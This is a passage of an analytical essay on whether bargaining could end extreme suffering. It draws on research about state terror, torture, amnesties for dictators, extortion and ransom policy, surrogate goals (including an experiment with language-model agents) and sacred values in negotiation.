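People in the districts hit hardest by the famine behaved more loyally than others when Moscow could punish them, and less loyally when it couldn't. Similarly, a 2017 survey in eastern Ukraine found that people who had lost relatives in the famine were more hostile to pro-Russian armed groups, except in towns those groups had recently controlled.

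Terror therefore produced both obedience and hatred, and the hatred lasted longer. A ruler who has used terror is in more danger without it than one who never used it, because he has made more enemies who are waiting for him to weaken. Zhukov similarly argues from his own work that a government that has crushed a rebellion by repression must keep its means of repression in place, or risk a new revolt as soon as a challenger appears.

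### Holding on to soldiers and officials

A ruler also needs people to fight for him when they would rather run away. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022) reconstructed the wartime careers of almost 12 million Red Army soldiers and linked them to more than two million prewar secret police files. Soldiers from places with more prewar arrests were less likely to desert, surrender or go missing, and more likely to be killed or wounded. They also won fewer medals for bravery.

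The researchers think this happens because repression makes people less willing to fight for the state but more afraid of what will happen if they don't. Frightened soldiers do what they are told and little more. The same pattern appeared among soldiers serving in the same units at the same time, which makes it less likely that commanders caused it by sending these men to more dangerous places and denying them medals they had earned. If the researchers are right, fear is a worse way to get effort from people, and a ruler who could win willing service would have a self-interested reason to prefer it.

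Cruelty can tie the people who commit it to the group they commit it for. An officer who has tortured prisoners may face prison or revenge if the regime falls, so he has a personal reason to defend it. In Sierra Leone's civil war, the Revolutionary United Front forced some of the children it abducted to kill relatives or neighbours, which made it very hard for them to go home.

An officer who has tortured for a ruler stays loyal because his crimes have removed his alternatives. High pay secures loyalty less well, because a rival can always offer more. The ruler loses his control over the officer if someone else can offer a believable pardon. A bargain that protected former torturers would therefore weaken the regime even before it spared any victims, and the ruler would have reason to block it.

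### Making prisoners talk

People who defend torture in public debate usually say that it yields information. Wantchekon and Healy (1999), in *The "Game" of Torture*, analyse it as a contest between a state, a torturer and a victim who don't know enough about each other. The torturer may be sadistic or reluctant, and the victim may be able to resist for a long time or hardly at all. Even a reluctant torturer may inflict pain to find out whether the victim will break, and even a weak victim may hold out briefly to find out whether the torturer will stop. So once a state endorses torture, some torture will take place even if both the torturer and the victim would prefer to avoid it.

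In *The "Game" of Torture*, when the state's aim is intimidation, every type of torturer behaves like a sadist, and torture becomes crueller and more widespread. Recruiting kinder interrogators would not help. The only effective remedy Wantchekon and Healy see is a culture in which individuals resist, which is a lot to expect of victims.

*Torture and the Commitment Problem*, by the economists Baliga and Ely (2016), explains why torture may extract little information. It assumes that torturing someone has some drawback for the interrogator, who may find it repugnant, fear prosecution or need the cell for another prisoner. He would do best if he could commit himself to stop hurting a prisoner who talks and to go on hurting one who stays silent, even after concluding that the silent prisoner probably knows nothing.

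An interrogator can't commit to stopping once a prisoner talks, or to continuing if the prisoner stays silent. Once a prisoner reveals one hiding place, the interrogator knows that he is informed and has every reason to demand the next. If a prisoner says nothing for long enough, the interrogator decides he is wasting his time and moves on. An informed prisoner can foresee both, so he has two reasons to keep quiet. Baliga and Ely quote an al-Qaeda manual that advises silence, warning that a little information only brings more torture.

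Suppose half of all prisoners know something, and an informed prisoner has an even chance of breaking each day. After one day of silence, the probability that a prisoner is informed falls from a half to a third. After four days, it is about 6 per cent. An interrogator who gives up when the probability drops below 10 per cent will stop then, so a prisoner who can last four days will keep his secret.

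In the full model, only a limited number of rounds of torture are worth continuing, and that limit doesn't depend on how valuable the secret is. If the interrogator can reconsider every hour instead of every day, those rounds take much less time, so the prisoner has less pain to fear. As the rounds get shorter, the value of torture falls toward zero. Harsher methods can also make matters worse for the interrogator. If he can use waterboarding, a prisoner who talks under sleep deprivation can expect waterboarding next, which gives him less reason to start talking.

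Small payments for each piece of information don't have this weakness. The interrogator is willing to pay because he gets information in return, and the prisoner can stop talking if the payments stop. For an interrogator who wants only information, this method may therefore be better than torture even without a side payment, though a prisoner devoted to his cause might refuse the money.

This result depends on the interrogator being reluctant to torture. One who doesn't mind hurting innocent people can credibly threaten to continue for as long as it takes. Baliga and Ely consider employing such a person, which gives informed prisoners more reason to talk. But he can't credibly promise to stop when they do, and if he has plenty of time, his employer ends up worse off than before. They don't consider torture meant to terrorise or to obtain false confessions. A regime preparing a show trial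 doesn't care whether a confession is true, and any prisoner can sign one, so neither commitment problem need prevent the regime from getting it.

*Torture Is Not a Game* objects to treating torture as a strategic contest at all. It criticizes a similar model in Schiemann's *Interrogational Torture*, arguing that the model hides what torture really is and invites officials to use the mathematics to improve torture. Schiemann used a model because evidence is scarce. He quotes the political scientist Darius Rejali, who wrote a long history of modern torture and judged the record "too fragmentary" for precise claims about cause and effect.

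The best-known cases are disputed. An FBI agent who questioned Abu Zubaydah, the first senior al-Qaeda prisoner held by the United States, says that Zubaydah identified Khalid Sheikh Mohammed under ordinary questioning and stopped talking when the CIA began to torture him. The CIA says that Mohammed gave it nothing useful at first. The Washington Post reported that he began to cooperate after days without sleep and 183 instances of waterboarding, but others say that interrogators had by then gone back to building rapport with him. Conrad, Conrad and colleagues recount that a Senate committee's 2014 report accused the CIA of brutality that brought no security benefit, and that the CIA's director defended the agency in response.

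Sullivan (2014), in *The (in)effectiveness of torture for combating insurgency*, used monthly records from Guatemalan municipalities between 1977 and 1994, during the civil war, to compare places where government forces had tortured people with similar places where they hadn't. Torture was not robustly linked to how many people the insurgents killed afterwards, but killings by government forces rose significantly.

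A reader of Sullivan's summary asked whether torture caused the extra killings or whether the army had simply abandoned restraint in both torture and killing at once. The comparison can't fully settle this. A count of insurgent killings also doesn't capture everything a regime might want, since torture that failed to stop guerrillas could still have frightened trade unionists or students into silence. The evidence for torture as a source of information is weak, and considerably weaker than the evidence that terror can produce obedience.

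### What would a substitute cost?

What it would take to end instrumental cruelty depends on what its users get from it and how else they could get it. A police force that beats suspects because it has no other way of solving crimes could accept a forensic laboratory and better-trained detectives instead. If these methods cost more, outsiders could pay the difference. Nobody's survival depends on the beatings, and the police could still make every arrest worth making. Much of the world's torture may be of this kind, and it fits well with the argument that bargaining could cheaply rule out extreme suffering.

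Cruelty is harder to replace when it is used to secure obedience, but Zhukov suggests some substitutes for mass violence. A government needs less violence if it can accurately identify its opponents, cut them off from foreign support, or censor what they say. A ruler might therefore give up massacres in exchange for better surveillance.

Someone who cared only about extreme suffering might accept that trade, and the ruler might agree to it without compensation. But people who value privacy, free speech or the chance to change their government would be giving up something important so that the ruler could keep control without bloodshed. They would have to agree or be compensated, so the trade would require more than a small sacrifice from other value systems. Surveillance also makes selective torture easier, because the police can find the people they want to hurt. Those bargaining to prevent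 suffering would then depend on a stronger ruler to keep his word.

### Can a frightened ruler afford to stop?

Some rulers risk death as well as the loss of control. Suppose a dictator values keeping power at 100 and losing it, which would mean his death, at 0. Terror gives him an 80 per cent chance of keeping power, so his position is worth 80 to him. Without terror, his chance would fall to 50 per cent and his position would be worth 50, so he would lose 30 by stopping.

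A payment of 30 wouldn't be enough, because he can enjoy the money only if he survives. If giving up terror would leave him a 50 per cent chance of survival, the payment has to be worth 60. If it would leave him only a 10 per cent chance, the payment has to be worth 700, seven times as much as power itself.

The buyer could offer the dictator safety instead of money, for example by letting him go into exile or retire under an amnesty. Suppose a comfortable exile would be worth 90 to him. He should prefer it to a position worth 80 only if he thinks there is at least an 89 per cent chance that his hosts and successors will keep their word. Making the exile more luxurious helps very little, because even if it were as good as ruling, he would still need to put the chance at 80 per cent or more.

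If the ruler's chance of staying in power through terror had fallen to 30 per cent, he would accept the same exile even if the promise had only a one in three chance of being kept. Rulers are therefore most willing to accept exile when they are nearly beaten, after they have already done most of the harm.

Such promises to departing rulers have sometimes been kept and sometimes broken. Idi Amin, whose regime killed very many Ugandans, lived in Saudi Arabia until his death in 2003. That same year, Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia and accepted asylum in Nigeria, and the warring parties signed a peace agreement a week later. In 2006, Nigeria agreed to hand him over at the request of Liberia's new government. An international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for helping rebels in Sierra Leone, including the Revolutionary United Front. The peace that his departure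 had helped to bring to Liberia lasted after he lost his asylum.

Augusto Pinochet tried to protect himself from prosecution. His military government in Chile decreed an amnesty in 1978, and he stayed on as head of the army for eight years after leaving the presidency in 1990. But the amnesty did not bind other countries, and British police arrested him in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. Britain eventually sent him home on grounds of ill health, and he died in 2006 without a conviction. By then, his case had established what Hajjar (2009), in *Does Torture Work*, calls the "Pinochet precedent", that even a former head of state can face prosecution.

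Pinochet had already left office when that happened, so the weakness of his guarantee did not keep Chile under military rule. But it showed later rulers that a promise by one government might not restrain another. Wider prosecution should discourage some future rulers from using torture, but it gives those who have already used it more reason to hold on to power. There are too few cases here to tell which effect is larger.

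A more reliable host would make exile more attractive to a ruler. When Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024, he went to Russia, a powerful state that had fought on his side and had its own reasons for protecting him. But a ruler who can count on such a refuge may also feel freer to be cruel while in power. His exile also doesn't protect the thousands of officers and policemen left behind. They need an amnesty, and if they doubt that a future government will respect it, they may fight on after he has gone or prevent him from leaving.

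Victims usually have no say when others grant an amnesty, although it takes away their chance of justice. People with retributive values will count the torturer's comfortable retirement as a serious loss. They may be able to block the deal or undo it later, so the buyer may need their agreement as well as the ruler's.

Cruelty is much easier to rule out before it begins. A ruler who has never tortured anyone has no torturers to protect and far fewer people waiting to take revenge, so he can safely agree not to start. An early compromise could rule out government by terror for little more than the resources needed to keep order in other ways. If some of the parties already depended on fear, the others would have to offer them safety, which no one may be able to guarantee.

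## Does caring about suffering invite threats?

Someone with no desire to cause suffering may still do so if others will give up resources to stop it. Suppose Alice doesn't care about animals either way, but Bob would give up a great deal to spare them. Forethought points out that Alice could then threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gave her resources, which she would spend on things he doesn't value at all. The argument that bargaining could rule out extreme suffering with little sacrifice assumes that few people want such suffering. Alice doesn't want it either, and would hurt the animals only because Bob cares about them.

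### Threats and trades

Victoria and Paul, who traded vegetarianism for charity, both thought their agreement made the world better. Bob can't think the same about meeting Alice, because he loses resources if he gives in to her threat, and the animals may suffer if he refuses. Without her, he would have kept his resources and the animals would have been safe.

But this comparison isn't enough to identify a threat. Suppose Bob pays a farmer to give up a painful process. Bob would have been better off if the farmer had never existed, even though the farmer hasn't threatened anyone. To tell the farmer from Alice, we also have to imagine the world without Bob. The farmer would still use the painful process because it saves him money, while Alice would leave the animals alone. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, similarly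 describe threateners as announcing harmful actions they would otherwise have no interest in taking.

A trade can turn into something like a threat. In the earlier example, where a minority paid a majority to give up a painful process, the price was still 4 units when the painless method was free. The majority would then gain nothing by using the painful process, so it would be collecting the 4 units only because of what it might do if the minority refused. Similarly, a farmer who was paid to close a barn where animals suffer might open another to get paid for closing that one too.

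### How much damage could threats do?

Forethought argues that even rare threats could outweigh the gains from trade if bad things count for much more than good ones. Suppose people spend 99 per cent of all resources on good things and 1 per cent on carrying out threats. If a unit of bad cancels a unit of good, the future is worth 0.99 minus 0.01, or 0.98, which is close to the maximum of 1. If each unit of bad counts 100 times as much, the future is worth 0.99 minus 1.00, or -0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing.

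People with suffering-focused views already think bad things matter more than good ones. Others might reach the same result if creating agony turns out to take far fewer resources than creating enough happiness to make up for it. The 1 per cent is only an illustration. Forethought says it hasn't looked into threats in much depth and that little has been published on them, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

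Someone who cares only about suffering would instead ask whether a compromise with threats contains more suffering than no compromise. Suppose that without a deal, 5 per cent of resources would go into painful processes. A deal reduces this to 0.05 per cent, but people then spend 1 per cent on carrying out threats. If every unit causes the same amount of suffering, the deal still removes almost four fifths of it. But a threatener would be trying to cause suffering, which painful processes produce only as a by-product. If a unit spent on threats caused ten times as much suffering, the deal would roughly double the total. Factions fighting for sole control could also threaten each other, so not all of the suffering from threats would be due to the compromise.

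People who care about suffering can lose even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought suggests that those with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion. They would then have little left to offer the ordinary farmer.

### Why would anyone carry out a threat?

If Alice and Bob each knew exactly what the other would do, no animals would suffer. Alice would make the threat only if Bob was going to pay, and once he had paid she would have no reason to hurt the animals. Threats can end in suffering when people misjudge each other.

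Game theorists study this kind of misjudgement with a game called Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each either swerves or dares to drive straight on. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each loses 9. If each driver is sure the other will swerve, both will dare and crash. Better-informed drivers can crash too. In one equilibrium, each driver dares one time in six, so they crash in one game out of 36.

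Bob may not know whether Alice would carry out her threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines cases where only the threatener knows how much she would lose by carrying out a threat, for example through damage to her reputation or the reactions of third parties. Concern for reputation can also make the worst outcome more likely. Alice may hurt the animals after Bob refuses because she wants people to believe her next threat, and Bob may refuse because he fears that giving in would bring further demands.

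In 1973, the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When asked, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The captors heard the news and murdered two Americans and a Belgian hours later. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), Nixon's answer about this one case then became general American policy.

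People also die because of simple mistakes. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study of hostage policy by the think tank New America, describes how Pierre Korkie, a South African held in Yemen, died during an American rescue attempt in 2014, hours before his captors were due to release him for $200,000.

### Does refusing to pay prevent kidnapping?

Bob's obvious defence is to refuse every demand. Governments have tried this with kidnappers for decades, and the evidence on whether it works is mixed.

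Paying can bring more demands. In the 1790s, the US Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews held by pirates from Algiers, and pirates from Tripoli then demanded their own payment. Pirates kidnapped another 700 Americans over the next 20 years, according to War on the Rocks, a national security website. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), Brandt, George and Sandler studied three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013.

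New America counted at least 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's policy on ransoms and the number of its citizens kidnapped. France has often paid ransoms and Britain, which has a similar population, has refused, but kidnappers took 143 French and 137 British hostages. These totals don't account for how many people from each country travelled to dangerous places. They could also hide a real effect if kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can find, because a French ransom would then encourage the kidnapping of British people too, and Britain would gain little from refusing alone.

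Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s, also doubts that refusing concessions deters kidnappers much. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), he explains that kidnappers may not know about the policy or may not believe it. The United States broke the policy in the 1980s by secretly selling arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. Kidnappers may also want publicity, or a shield against attack, more than ransom. Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers and destroying their groups matters more, because kidnappings decline where the authorities do this. HSToday, a security news site, says this happened in Latin America, often through brutal repression, and that the decline reinforced the belief that refusing concessions had worked.

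Refusal also endangers people already held captive. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. Some of this gap probably reflects greater hostility towards the United States.

A rough calculation suggests that deterrence doesn't make up for this. Suppose kidnappers take 100 people from a country that refuses to pay. At the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, they would take 187 if it made concessions. If they free a third of the hostages when the country refuses and 81 per cent when it concedes, about 67 people end up dead or still captive under refusal, and about 36 under concessions. This leaves out anyone the kidnappers harm with the ransom money, but it shows how a policy could prevent many threats and still increase the number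 that end badly.

In one respect, Alice should be easier to deter than a kidnapper. She wants only Bob's resources, so she would gain nothing from a threat she knew he would ignore.

### Refusal and the law

Bob could also lose some honest deals if he adopts a policy of refusal. If he can't reliably tell a threat from a trade, he may have to stop paying anyone who causes suffering, including the farmer. Baumann (2018) adds in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that such policies leave threateners worse off, so threateners may punish people who adopt them to discourage others. They would aim that punishment at what Bob really cares about.

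The law could forbid Alice from making threats. Most legal systems already prohibit blackmail, but Forethought notes that they usually set a high threshold for what counts. For example, you can legally ask a friend for money by saying you'll be sad without it, even if your sadness would distress them. Forethought suspects it would be very difficult to draw an objective line that excluded every destructive threat. It also isn't sure that all parties would accept such a law or that the law would last.

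Governments can also try to stop people from paying ransoms. Britain has banned insurers from reimbursing those paid to terrorists. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, a senior American official reportedly told the family of James Foley, a hostage whom Islamic State beheaded, that they would face prosecution if they paid. Bans like these may make refusal more believable, but if several independent powers shared the future, there might be no court that could enforce a ban on all of them.

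### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann's own proposal, the surrogate goal, would not stop threats but would make it harmless to carry them out. Someone who fears death threats could come to care just as strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist could then threaten to make the sphere, and if the victim refused to pay, nobody would die. If Bob adopted the same goal, Alice might threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to harm the animals. He could still lose resources to her, because the surrogate goal is only meant to avoid the suffering caused when a failed threat is carried out.

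People can't easily choose to care about platinum spheres, so Baumann has in mind future AI systems that act for themselves or for others. He suggests that people's anger when someone burns a flag or a holy book may be a rough human equivalent.

Threateners would have to believe that Bob held the new goal and find it about as attractive a target as the old one. If it were less attractive, they would go back to threatening the animals, and if it were more attractive, Bob would face more extortion. Bob would also have a reason to hide or abandon the goal after adopting it, since it attracts threats.

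A further difficulty is that many people care about suffering, so a threat to torture animals puts pressure on all these people at once. If each had a different surrogate goal, Alice might find it easier to threaten the animals than to threaten each person separately. Their surrogate goals would need to overlap as their real concerns do, and Baumann doesn't know how they could coordinate on such goals.

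Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea with language models acting as agents. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless one that would cost the threatener the same. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business, or to burn $100. The researchers wanted each model to give in to the harmless threat as often as it normally gave in to the ordinary one.

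Simply telling the models to do this worked badly. Training them on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step method. A model first checked whether the scenario contained a harmless threat, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for training.

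These results show that software can be made to respond as required, but the experiment included no threatener who had to decide whether the agent really had the surrogate goal. A threatener would also have no reason to choose the harmless threat over the ordinary one if the agent responded to both in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the ordinary threat, though this could backfire if the threatener ignored the surrogate goal.

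### Making a clash less destructive

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, however the parties would otherwise have behaved. Two drivers playing Chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would refuse. They could accept a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing about who would win.

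Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which the drivers replace the original game with a milder one.

| Choices | Original scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new score is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change how daring compares with swerving, so the drivers should make the same choices. But neither does worse in any outcome, and a crash now gives each of them −2 instead of −9. The improvement is possible because the second driver has another move, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never normally choose it. But if both commit in advance, they can use it and have the first driver give 3 back to the second, which leaves them with 5 and 3.

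Without a move like this, the drivers could sell a contract to an outsider and choose to dare or swerve only on paper. If both chose to dare, they would pay the outsider 24 units instead of crashing, leaving each as badly off as if they had crashed. They would therefore have the same reasons to swerve as before, and they would keep the money from selling the contract. Similarly, a failed threat could end in a payment to someone else instead of agony.

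*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes another version, in which the parties act through computer programs. When the programs would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, they replace it with one that is better for both sides, a step called renegotiation.

All these schemes require the parties to make commitments they can't break and to take the substitute as seriously as the real conflict. The parties also have to choose among several possible improvements, which may favour different sides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments makes improvements more common and larger, but tends to make this choice harder.

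The schemes suit Alice because she doesn't care whether the animals suffer. A sadist, or someone who thought the victims deserved to suffer, would accept a harmless substitute only with compensation.

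## What if a party refuses to trade at all?

Compensation works only on people who will accept it. Most parents wouldn't sell a child at any price, and the offer alone would appal them. Some people feel the same way about a holy city, or about letting a murderer go unpunished. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to weigh against money or other ordinary goods. If ending some form of extreme suffering required a party to give up a sacred value, the calculations so far would not apply, because the party would not accept any compensation.

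Psychologists call the exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary good a taboo trade-off, and people find such exchanges offensive even to consider. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, trace the offence to the different ways people organise their relationships. Families share things freely, soldiers defer to rank, members of a car pool take equal turns, and shoppers pay a price. People take offence when someone applies the rules of the market to a relationship that runs on other rules. In such cases, Fiske and Tetlock write, "to compare is to destroy". For example, if a mother offered to nurse her sick child on condition that the child sign a contract to pay her $30 an hour on reaching the age of 21, the child would doubt her love, whatever the rate.

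Whether an exchange seems shameful can also depend on its direction. Fiske and Tetlock describe the Tiv of northern Nigeria, who respected a man for turning food into prestige goods such as cattle but scorned him for turning cattle back into food. Americans can buy a birthday present but are not supposed to sell one they have received. In a bargain over suffering, the buyer gives up resources to end agony, which few people would find shameful. But a seller who regards what he is giving up as sacred would be making the shameful kind of exchange, and he may feel corrupted by a deal that the buyer considers generous.

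### Offers that cause offence

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, measured how people react to such exchanges. In their study, 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists, judged 14 purchases. Five were ordinary, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and nine were ones that American law forbids or restricts, such as buying votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. Outrage averaged 4.5 out of 7 for the forbidden or restricted purchases and 2.7 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians showed little outrage at either kind, so what counts as taboo depends on a person's politics.

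The students could also volunteer to help fight a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were keener to volunteer after reading the list of forbidden purchases than before. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, and think that merely contemplating a taboo trade-off can leave people feeling contaminated, so they try to reaffirm their values. Reading the list may also have made the students think the proposal was more likely to pass.

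In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who had to decide whether to save a five-year-old called Johnny. In one version, Johnny's liver transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the other, there was only one liver, and another boy needed it just as badly. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long thought. The table shows how much outrage readers felt towards him on a scale from 1 to 7.

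| Robert's decision | Quick | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny, not the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Saves the money, not Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Saves one boy, not the other | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Readers thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose between two children, but worse of him for taking his time when the choice was between a child and money, even if he ended up saving the child. Similarly, a negotiator whose followers regard the disputed matter as sacred may lose their trust by studying an offer, even if he later turns it down. He therefore has a reason to reject it at once, before he finds out how good it is.

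Readers accepted that Robert could weigh one life against another, which Tetlock and colleagues call a tragic trade-off. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, argue that natural selection equipped people to balance conflicting moral values instead of always sacrificing one completely. Whether people see a trade-off as taboo or tragic also depends on how it is described. If readers had been told that the hospital would use Johnny's $1 million to save other children, many would presumably have judged Robert less harshly. According to Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Tetlock and colleagues also caution that people's choices may contradict what they say about sacred values.

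So a party that calls something sacred may still have a price, but the offence will raise it. In the earlier example, a majority needed at least 1.8 units to replace a painful process, and a minority would pay up to 8. Suppose the majority finds payment degrading, and the insult cancels half the value of each unit it receives. Its lowest price then doubles to 3.6. If the insult cancels 0.8 of each unit, the lowest price is 9, which is more than the minority will pay. If the insult outweighs the whole unit, no payment will work, and larger offers make the majority less willing to accept.

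### Paying for peace

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, looked for people who react this way to larger offers. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone considered hypothetical peace deals that would create two states but required their own side to give up something important. A third of each group, chosen at random, saw only this basic deal. Another third saw it with an added benefit, such as money. The rest saw it with a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up or compromised something it held sacred. Each group took part in two such experiments, and these are examples from each.

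| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
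| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

All the participants opposed these compromises, but only some treated the issue as sacred, meaning they would reject a trade no matter how much their people gained. These absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees.

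The added benefit made the other participants less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The absolutists reacted badly even in a version where the settlers' reward was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of war or terrorism, instead of cash. Ginges and Atran describe people in such conflicts as acting on principles rather than prospects.

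The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that the students would express intense anger and disgust, and that refugees would say they felt joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. Absolutists seem to have cared whether both sides gave up something sacred. They probably weren't just treating the concession as a sign that the other side would keep its word, because it didn't make them more confident that the deal would succeed.

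These answers show less anger, but they don't show that participants would accept the deals. The deals were hypothetical, and dividing each group by attitude and type of deal left fairly small samples. Only about 90 absolutist settlers, for example, would have seen each type. But the participants' homes and futures depended on the conflict, so their answers are better evidence about real disputes than students' opinions of a fictional hospital manager.

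Later research suggests that such values can form quickly. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found in 2010 that some Iranians treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred, though it had no ancient religious meaning. These people disapproved more of a deal to end the programme if it included money. In *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), an extract published by The Dish, the anthropologist Scott Atran says that he and his colleagues found a similar effect over Jerusalem, Islamic law and the Palestinian right of return. But Atran, Ginges and the psychologist Douglas Medin worked on both the 2007 study and the Iranian one, so these findings are not independent replications.

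In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and they suggest that reframing a dispute can help to settle it. Symbolic concessions take few resources, but one side has to make the first one. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948" before any talks about the right of return. A retired Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once the group recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

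Suffering reducers may find it hard to match an opponent's sacrifice. If the only thing they hold sacred is that nobody should be in agony, they can't give that up without defeating the purpose of the bargain. They might still be able to offer recognition, for example by publicly acknowledging what a murderer's victims lost while asking the families to accept a milder sentence. They would do better with allies who care about several things, because those allies could concede something else.

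Even a matching sacrifice may not satisfy a fanatic. The philosopher Paul Katsafanas, in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019), describes fanatics as people who need to treat a sacred value as unconditional to preserve their sense of who they are. They identify with a group that shares the value and feel threatened when others don't accept it. Someone who refuses to sell a shrine can still live next to people who ignore it, but a fanatic may find their indifference intolerable. A deal that lets everyone live by their own values would then not address his main complaint.

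### Trades that most people would accept

Victoria and Paul kept their convictions when they traded vegetarianism for charity, and so did the colleagues who sent their gun-control donations to Oxfam. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, tested how many Americans would accept a deal like the colleagues' one. In the first of two experiments, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and that a stranger had $100 for the opposite cause. A mutual friend suggested that they both give the money to a charity they liked, such as a children's hospital. Of the participants who considered donations to the Democrats or Republicans, 86 per cent accepted, compared with 73 per cent of those who considered donations to campaigns for or against abortion rights.

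Pelc tried to make the deal less attractive in the second experiment by holding it in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, including only Democrats and Republicans, and sending the money to public parks. Even so, 83 per cent of the 2,139 participants accepted. The rate was 78 per cent among strong partisans and 88 per cent among moderates. Whether the other donor was a moderate or a strong partisan made almost no difference.

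Pelc also asked everyone in the first experiment, including those who accepted, for their main reason to hesitate.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side uses donations better | 12% | 14% |
| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
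| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the most common single concern on both issues. But the two moral objections together made up 29 per cent of answers about abortion, exceeding distrust, and 18 per cent of answers about party politics. A reliable way to enforce deals would therefore remove only part of the resistance, and less of it on the issues people feel most strongly about.

Some participants had first read a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept a trade. The effect was strongest among people who judge actions mainly by rules, and disappeared among those who judge them mainly by results. Pelc suggests that the comparison may have reminded people of their discomfort with moral compromise. They may also dislike how Congress works. Either way, describing a bargain over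 suffering as ordinary political dealing could make people less willing to accept it.

In *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a separate account of the experiments, Pelc suggests that taking part in a moral trade may make people more tolerant of their opponents. In the detailed results, however, people who had been told that their opponent agreed to the deal were only slightly more tolerant, and the difference was not statistically significant.

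Pelc's acceptance rates are encouraging, but nobody had to give up real money. The deal also resembled the symbolic concessions that worked in the Middle East, because the opponent made the same sacrifice and neither side took a payment. We can't conclude that 73 per cent of campaigners on abortion would accept cash to stop campaigning. A better test nearly took place in 2012, when a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, planned a website, RePledge, to redirect opposing political donations to charity. The federal election authorities approved it, but he ran out of funds before it could start.

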